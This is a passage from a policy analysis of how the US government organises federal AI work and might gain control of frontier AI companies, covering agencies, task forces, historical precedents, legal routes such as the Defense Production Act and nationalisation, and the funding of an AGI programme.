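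Some scholars would leave the work divided. Martin Landau argued in a 1969 article on redundancy that overlap protects a government from failure, since a second office may catch what the first misses. This is a good reason to have two teams test the same model independently, but a much weaker defence of the current arrangement, in which most agencies do different jobs and so do not check each other.

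### Who works on AI in Washington

| Body | Main work on AI | Main committees in the House | Main committees in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 17 national laboratories, with supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise | Science; Armed Services | Energy; Armed Services |
| Commerce Department | Testing of models at NIST; licences to export advanced chips | Science; Foreign Affairs | Commerce; Banking |
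| Pentagon | Military AI systems and research | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies | Tracking foreign AI and threats to American developers | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection and competition | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Justice Department | Prosecutions and civil lawsuits | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| White House science office | Advice to the president and policy across agencies | Science | Commerce |

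This table lists twelve committees, and the two Appropriations Committees also decide how much each body may spend. The Energy Department is the best candidate to host a public body that builds AGI because it already runs secure sites and very large computers, and it leads the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science.

The Pentagon's AI office has far more money than any civilian body that tests AI. In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes and contracts will continue unchanged. These include the Maven Smart System, which supports military operations, and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models. In July the department gave one contractor an $821 million order for work on a single data platform. Outsiders may now find the office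 harder to follow. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts are urging the Pentagon to publish the kind of information the office used to provide.

Chip exports show how several agencies can end up with parts of one problem. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. According to Lau and colleagues, 225,000 of them were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November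 2026.

Poor coordination is only part of the explanation. The administration had decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. A single agency under the same president would have had to carry out that policy too.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's main civilian center for testing frontier models has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but companies don't have to take part.

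The center has no statute of its own and is a unit of NIST, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it without a vote in Congress. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its tiny staff has shrunk through departures. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the center as well. The center has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

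In October the White House moved to take closer control of the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That invitation would count against the simplest bureaucratic-politics explanation, in which Commerce fights the move. Both officials were unnamed and had an interest in how the story looks, so their accounts are weak evidence either way.

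Some critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because an evaluator close to the president may have more effect on his decisions but less freedom to publish results he dislikes. For a tester, the loss of independence seems to matter more, because a company can ignore a private warning more easily than a published one.

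Congress could give the center firmer support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorise funding for it. Obernolte hopes the House will pass AI legislation from the summer before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. That legislation would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

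Few people in Congress seem to object to the center itself, but its future is now tied to a harder dispute over state AI laws. A June proposal from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined a statute for existing federal AI programmes with a three-year block on state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes.

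### Four ways to organise the work

A president and Congress who want better coordination can choose among four arrangements, which differ in authority, money and how long they last.

| Arrangement | Authority over other agencies | Budget | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House coordinator | Access to the president, and little else unless a law adds more | A small White House staff | The president can end it, unless a statute created it |
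| Task force | Whatever powers its members already have in their own jobs | Staff and money from members' agencies | Usually ends on a set date |
| Lead agency | Its own legal powers, but none over agencies of equal rank | A share of one department's appropriation | As long as the department keeps the assignment, or the law requires it |
| New agency | Whatever Congress transfers to it | Its own appropriation | Until Congress changes the law |

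Congress can make a coordinator stronger than the first row suggests. The law that created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988 lets its director review other agencies' drug budgets. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget, and the Pentagon then added part of the money he wanted. In its draft final report, a commission on AI and national security proposed something similar, a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president with a full-time manager. The council was meant to fill gaps between existing White House bodies, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership*. But it would have coordinated technology policy in general and would not have built or licensed anything.

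In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for the extreme risks of AI, which covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It would have required developers of the largest models to notify the government before training and get a licence before release. The senators suggested that the licences could come from a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Commerce had NIST and export controls, and Energy had its laboratories and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. That December the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

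Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced AI systems through the department's testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. In 2026 most sponsors, including those of the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills, again chose the Department of Commerce, while Sanders and Casar called for a new department.

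Sponsors may have political as well as practical reasons for these choices. Obernolte sits on the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, so giving the work to NIST also keeps it under his committee's oversight. This fits the theory about committee patrons, though one case is weak evidence.

A lead agency with statutory authority is probably the best compromise for regulating a few companies. It avoids a large merger, and the center could start from the tests it already runs. The center would still need a way to get information from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which don't have to obey a commerce official. An agency that built AGI itself would need either the Energy Department's facilities or its own, because it would have little chance of keeping up with the companies if it had to negotiate with several departments each year for computers, secure buildings and cleared staff.

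### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders back Leading the Future.

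None of the four comes from Commerce, which tests the models, or from Energy, which has the laboratories. Other senior officials take part, but the published lists differ. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) lists Vance and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, with the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

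The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, not when it was announced, so the report is due on February 12, 2027. The White House has said that the Force was also set up for 120 days, so unless it is extended, it will close at about the time it delivers the report.

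At the first meeting, the leaders asked the president's council of science advisers to study cyberattacks, biological threats and the control of models. They also divided the work among committees. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads one on how companies report incidents, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and Cairncross lead a group on the White House Accord, and the Labor Department will receive reports on jobs. It is odd that Kupor, the head of the personnel office, leads the infrastructure committee when the Department of Homeland Security has an agency for protecting infrastructure.

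The announcements gave the Force no budget and no new legal powers. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody yet knew what authority the role would have, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models. Trahan complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and hacks, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

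Clayton's appointment put an intelligence chief in charge of what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as broad domestic technology and economic policy. As director of national intelligence, he already coordinates agencies that mostly answer to someone else, and the Force adds several more. Congress created the director's post in 2004 so that one person would lead the intelligence agencies, but most of them belong to the Pentagon. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill until it protected the secretary of defense's authority.

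Still, a task force can achieve something without powers of its own. In December, the task force's officials persuaded the companies to accept dates for carrying out the accord, and a chairman who can speak to the president has more influence than his legal authority gives him. That influence may not last. Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, created a task force to reform the intelligence agencies and closed it after just under a year, according to the Associated Press article *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year*.

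### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has set up a second task force with a very similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. The department created it in a memorandum of October 13, which it made public on November 5. Its leaders are Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

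According to the National Law Review, the body will organise the department's criminal and civil AI cases, keep the work of investigators and prosecutors from conflicting, and recommend priorities. It will also write guidance on prosecutions, advise on legislation and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will absorb an AI task force that the previous attorney general announced in January.

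In some ways this is what good coordination requires. The Justice Department has 93 US attorneys, and without a central office, two of them could unknowingly investigate the same company. Clayton's group now has one office to call, and the department absorbed an old task force rather than run two side by side.

But the new body also adds a step, because it may ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case involving AI. The memorandum does not seem to require its approval, but the National Law Review expects notification to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The new body's functions also overlap with those of Ferguson's committee, which brings the Justice Department and the FTC together on law enforcement. On paper, the administration has improved coordination within one department but complicated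 it between departments. A better test will be whether the two bodies agree on who takes the first serious case.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The fight over atomic energy after the Second World War is the closest precedent for taking a powerful technology away from an agency that wants to keep it. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, and the War Department's lawyers wrote the first bill for a permanent commission. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. The bill would have allowed serving officers to run the programme and set long prison sentences for leaking secrets. The House Military Affairs Committee, which May chaired, held one day of hearings on it before complaints from scientists forced a second.

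Scientists from the project then campaigned for civilian control. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to move the issue from its military committee to a new special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. In December he introduced a rival bill for a commission of five civilians, and President Truman supported it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the military's case in February 1946. Senator Arthur Vandenberg's compromise kept the commissioners civilian but added a military liaison committee, whose objections could go up to the president. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, ten months after the first bill.

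The commission took over the Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947, with about 4,000 government employees and nearly ten times as many contractors' staff. The Army lost a programme it had built and tried to keep, which is evidence against the claim that existing agencies always win. However, the Army's position was unusually weak because the project was a temporary wartime organisation whose scientists sided with the Army's opponents. The military also kept what mattered most to it, a say over weapons. NASA's founders made a similar bargain when they left military space work to the Pentagon, and an AGI agency would probably have to make a similar concession on military AI.

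The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics came to believe it was too lenient with the industry it promoted, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate bodies. An agency that built AGI and also licensed its own systems would have the same conflict of interest, so an independent body would need to inspect those systems.

### The Department of Homeland Security

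Creating the Department of Homeland Security was a much larger reorganisation, and it came after a coordinator had failed. Tom Ridge, who ran the White House office that President Bush set up after the September 11 attacks, had a small staff and no control over agencies' budgets. When he proposed combining the border agencies, the departments that would have lost them objected, and the plan stalled. In the spring of 2002 Bush had a few aides design a full department in secret. Most cabinet secretaries learned about it shortly before the public did, which left them little time to organise against it.

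The law brought together 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees, most of whom moved on March 1, 2003. The FBI and the CIA stayed out, although failures to share intelligence before the attacks had been a main reason for reform. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes that year. They warned that large mergers can take five to seven years to work properly.

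An AGI agency could be much smaller than the Department of Homeland Security. If Congress combined the testing center with a few teams from the Energy Department's laboratories, it would move hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand. But if the precedent holds, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would stay outside, as the FBI and CIA did in 2002, and the new agency would have no control over some of the government's most sensitive uses of AI. A delay of even two or three years would also be serious because new models appear every few months.

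Congress was far more willing to reorganise the executive branch than its own committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and it recommended that each house give one committee the main responsibility for overseeing the department. The House made its Homeland Security Committee permanent in 2005 but let other committees keep much of their authority over immigration, the Coast Guard and disaster relief. Later counts of the committees and subcommittees overseeing the department exceeded 100.

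The Atomic Energy Commission avoided this problem. The 1946 act set up a joint committee with nine members from each house and sent it all legislation on atomic energy, so the commission had one powerful patron. But the committee became protective of the programme and was rarely strict in overseeing it. Van Hollen has backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not said where he stands. The chairs now lobbying against a select panel in the House would lose much more to a joint committee with powers like those of 1946.

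## Gaining control of technology that companies own

An AGI agency that absorbed every federal AI office would still have no frontier model. Private companies own the models, own or rent most of the computing power, and employ the researchers. Supporters of a government programme often cite the Manhattan Project as proof that the state can overcome this obstacle, and the USCC commissioners named their plan after it.

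### Is the Manhattan Project the wrong precedent?

Critics of comparing an AGI project to the Manhattan Project say that the conditions of the 1940s no longer exist. The US government was the only customer for an atomic bomb, owned the plants, and had the single goal of building a working weapon before the war ended. AI companies have their own customers, property and aims. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the government might control AI, calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", and cites more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people in the industry.

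The number of people is weak evidence, since the Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 at its peak. Money matters more, because a company that refused to work on the bomb in 1942 could not have sold that work to anyone else, whereas the government is a fairly small customer for AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to afn.by's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade (Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*).

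A state project can use companies, and contractors did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. But the government kept the plants and the plutonium when DuPont left Hanford in 1946, whereas an AI company that ended a government contract would normally keep its models and staff.

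Private ownership is in one way less of an obstacle for AI than it would have been for the atomic bomb, because a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied. An official with access to the model could copy it onto government computers, so the government could acquire AGI without buying the company that built it. The government would still need researchers to improve the system, or newer models would soon overtake it.

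The goal is also harder to define than it was at Los Alamos, where scientists could test a bomb by exploding it, because officials do not agree on what would count as AGI. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), by the economist Sebastien Laye, instead proposes following the 2020 programme in which the government paid companies to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines. That model suits a privately owned industry much better, but it gave the government vaccines and left the companies in control of their technology.

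The Manhattan Project is still a useful example of how to manage contractors, but it shows little about how to take over an industry, because there was no private bomb programme at the time.

### How often the government has controlled new technology

The base rate, meaning how often the US government controlled comparable technologies in the past, gives a rough first estimate of how likely it is to control the first AGI. One such estimate used 27.5 important technologies from 1880 to 2023, drawn from a list by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. The government counted as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. It controlled 7.7 of them, or 28%. The fractions come from inventions with several developers, such as the electronic computer, which counted as one-third government-controlled.

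The rate of US government control was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% at other times. It was 38% for technologies that cost the equivalent of more than $1 billion today, but there were only eight of these, so reclassifying one would change the rate by more than 12 points. The list also included the car, which was invented in Germany in 1886. Counting it as a case without US government control lowers the rate, but it is weak evidence of how the US government treats American inventions.

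In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney later assembled 35 innovations in five classes, including only those developed in the United States. They also used a stricter test, under which the government had to decide whether and when development started and stopped, and had to acquire the result.

| Class | How they chose the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
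| General-purpose technologies | Many uses and effects across the economy | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Goals that a serious field was openly pursuing | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Cost above 0.1% of US gross domestic product | 78% |
| Past AI systems | American, widely cited and historically significant | 23% |

The estimated chance of a government-led AGI project ranges from about one in four to more than three in four, depending on the reference class. Weighting all five classes equally gives 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. Neither megaprojects nor past AI systems provide a probability that an official should rely on. The megaproject figure is probably too high, because in the past almost no one but governments could pay for work on that scale, and AI companies now can. Past AI systems are closer in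 subject, but many were research projects of little military value.

### A forecast of 34%

Anderson-Samways and Delaney then showed these data to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy in a three-hour workshop. They asked participants to assume that someone in the United States would build an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. This is a narrower milestone than AGI. On average, participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the system, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

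Participants divided the 34% among five forms of project:

- a government-led consortium of several laboratories, 14%
- a contract with one company, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- nationalisation of a company partway through its project, 4%
- legal compulsion of a company, 3%

People who expected a government project mostly cited competition with China. Those who doubted it thought officials would prefer to support private developers, would act too slowly, or would acquire the system only after a company had finished it. Discussion hardly changed anyone's forecast. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a government project producing "transformative AI", a related but different milestone, at 13%.

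Laye wrote that the workshop confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible", but a forecast of about one in three does not support such a strong claim. The figures do support his view that the government would work through companies, since a consortium or a contractor accounts for 23 of the 34 points. The forecasts predate the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which the defense secretary proposed compelling the company.

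### Contracts

A contract is the simplest legal route. Officials can pay a company to build a system, and the contract can give them a copy of the model and the right to start or stop training. But Congress controls the money, and the company can refuse the contract or any of its terms.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", but the company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed in early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) notes that the label is meant for companies that might expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours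 after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Courts have reached conflicting decisions on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable because Anthropic's restrictions might cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

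The dispute shows that even a small customer can put heavy pressure on a company, since Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It also shows the advantage of having several suppliers. But Hegseth wanted wider use of an existing model. A contract that let officials decide when a company trains its next model would be a much bigger demand.

### The Defense Production Act

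If a company refuses to cooperate, the president can use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Title I lets him require companies to accept federal contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work. Officials can attach priority ratings and delivery dates to these orders (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Title III lets him offer financial incentives to expand domestic production.

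Days before he called Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth proposed using the Act to make the company supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin saw a contradiction between that label and the proposal, which treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Hegseth did not carry out the proposal, so the courts have not decided whether Title I can force a company to provide an AI model on the government's terms.

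*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president could go much further by compelling companies to accept contracts for a government project and controlling the distribution of computing power. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, even though the companies would stay in private hands. According to the paper, a literal reading of the Act appears to permit this, but its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

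The law and its regulations give companies several grounds for a challenge. The president can control the general distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. A supplier may also reject a priority order for something it does not normally provide, and Anthropic could argue that this includes a version of Claude without its usual restrictions. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when the executive branch claims powers of vast economic importance. But judges often defer to presidents on defence, so a company could not count on winning.

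President Biden used the Act more modestly. His 2023 order on AI, which Trump later rescinded, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but gave it no control over training.

Congress can also let the Act lapse. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent gaps, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend them for five years but add conditions on using Title I. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in late October the administration was still directing money under the Act to energy projects, including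 a gas pipeline. Title I may nonetheless have lapsed, because the administration can spend existing funds without the power to compel anyone.

A less coercive part of the Act, which has no expiry date, may be more useful for AGI. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. A consortium, which workshop participants thought was the most likely form of project, would probably need such protection because rivals would be pooling their research.

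### A licensing statute

A licensing law would let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model without buying anything. Congress has imposed stricter controls before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, and companies could not build their own power reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. But no civilian nuclear industry existed in 1946 to fight that law, whereas an AI licensing law would face industry lobbying and probably a veto from Trump.

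Companies might challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The ruling is not a binding precedent, because the court later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The argument would be strongest for developers who publish their models. A law that licensed large training runs would be easier to defend, because it would regulate an industrial activity.

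Congress would also have to define the systems it wanted to license. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, so a law that didn't define "AGI" precisely would invite lawsuits. Even a successful licensing law would not give the government researchers or copies of the models, so licensing alone would suit an agency that regulates AGI but not one that builds it.

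### Buying shares

In June 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a later interview with TIME, he said "I might" and pointed to the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in that 2025 deal, the government got about 9.9% of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion, with no seat on the board.

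A stake like the government's in Intel brings in money if the company does well, but gives the government very little control. Buying more shares would not always help. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google, hold most of the votes through special shares, so the government could own more than half of either company and still lose a shareholder vote. The government paid for its Intel stake with chip subsidies that Congress had already funded. Without a similar fund for AI, Congress would have to appropriate the money or a company would have to donate the shares.

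A golden share could give the government more control at less cost, because its holder can veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments intervene when AI threatens public safety. The Trump administration obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The government would have less bargaining power over an AI company that did not need permission for a sale. It also could not use a veto to make a company build anything, though a veto could be enough to stop a dangerous training run.

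### Nationalisation and the steel seizure case

Nationalisation would give the government the company itself. Some commentators call for this, including Ackerman in the October 2026 essay *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer opposes it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), writing that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control.

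The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, normally its market value. Anthropic has been seeking a valuation near $2 trillion in its planned share offering, and OpenAI a valuation of $1.4 trillion from private investors. Buying both at those prices would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year. Congress would have to approve the money, and the owners could sue for more.

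Temporary control would be cheaper than buying an AI company. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners payments based on their recent earnings, and they got the railways back in 1920. A similar law could let the government run an AI company during an emergency.

President Truman tried to take over an industry without such a law. On April 8, 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman argued that a steel shortage would endanger American troops, and he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had considered giving the president the power to seize plants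 in labour disputes and had decided against it.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 2 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. The companies got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

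A president who seized an AI company today would have less legal authority to rely on than Truman had when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers considered too slow for the steel dispute. That power lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Supreme Court did not accept a wartime need for steel as justification, so it is unlikely to accept a peacetime race for AGI, although judges might treat an immediate threat from an AI system differently.

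The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of steel mills may protect AI companies less well in practice than it protected steel companies. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before returning them. In that time, officials could copy an AI company's most advanced models, and a court that ordered them to delete the copies would have trouble checking that they had done so. The company could therefore lose exclusive control of its technology even if it won its case.

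### Staff, pay and clearances

Researchers can resign under any of these routes, and the government can't make them stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Participants in the forecasting workshop saw a similar risk of resignations if the government nationalised a company or compelled it to work.

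Federal pay makes it hard to replace AI experts. Most civil servants are on the General Schedule, which limits salaries to a little under $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times as much before counting salary. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists hiring AI experts as a priority so that agencies know what AI to buy and how to use it, and building AGI would take far more of them.

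Contractors can pay more than the government can, which is one reason most staff at the Energy Department's laboratories are not federal employees. But many contracts limit how much of each person's salary the government will reimburse. The limit was $646,000 in 2024, with narrow exceptions for some scientists and engineers. A company could pay the rest if it expected to profit from the project.

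Secrecy would slow hiring further. In late 2024 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, and foreigners can get only limited access, up to the "secret" level. MacroPolo, a research group, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures show where people studied, not their citizenship, and many of the foreign graduates will have become Americans. Even so, a citizens-only project would probably lose a substantial share of the best researchers.

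The Manhattan Project was more flexible about employing foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first reactor in 1942. But the British group at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union. An AGI agency could also relax its rules on foreign staff, but it would risk a similar leak.

### What the companies have asked for

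OpenAI has been the most open to a public stake. It discussed giving the government 5% of the company as part of a plan to share AI profits with Americans. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking, but the company would still control its research. A source told Reuters that, as of July, Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Anthropic does want regulators to block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to Ackerman, who thinks this proposal is far too permissive.

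Either company might want more from the government in an emergency. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, China began a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have passed a threshold for AGI and asked for direct government support. Participants concentrated on the government's ability to understand events at home and abroad, and on a framework for working with the companies.

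If a company actually made such a request, many of the legal obstacles would disappear, because the government would not have to compel or seize anything. Officials could negotiate for a copy of the model and a say over training, and the company's researchers would have less reason to leave. Officials would still have to persuade Congress to pay, and rival companies would object to public money going to a competitor.

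## Funding: paying for a programme at the frontier

Even a company that wanted to share its research with the government would expect payment. An agency that built AGI itself would need much more money. People usually estimate the sum by scaling up the costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

### What 0.4% of GDP means today

Chessen and Martell's figure of $100 billion a year, or 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), is already too low. GDP ran at $33.01 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee (JEC), so 0.4% is now $132 billion. The faster growth reported in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) would add only about $0.2 billion to that.

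The 0.4% figure also needs correcting. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives it as the share of GDP in each programme's most expensive year, and average spending was much lower. The table converts the peak and average shares to today's money, assuming federal spending of $7 trillion a year. Each average is the programme's total cost divided by total GDP over the same years.

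| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% ($132 billion) | 0.4% ($132 billion) |
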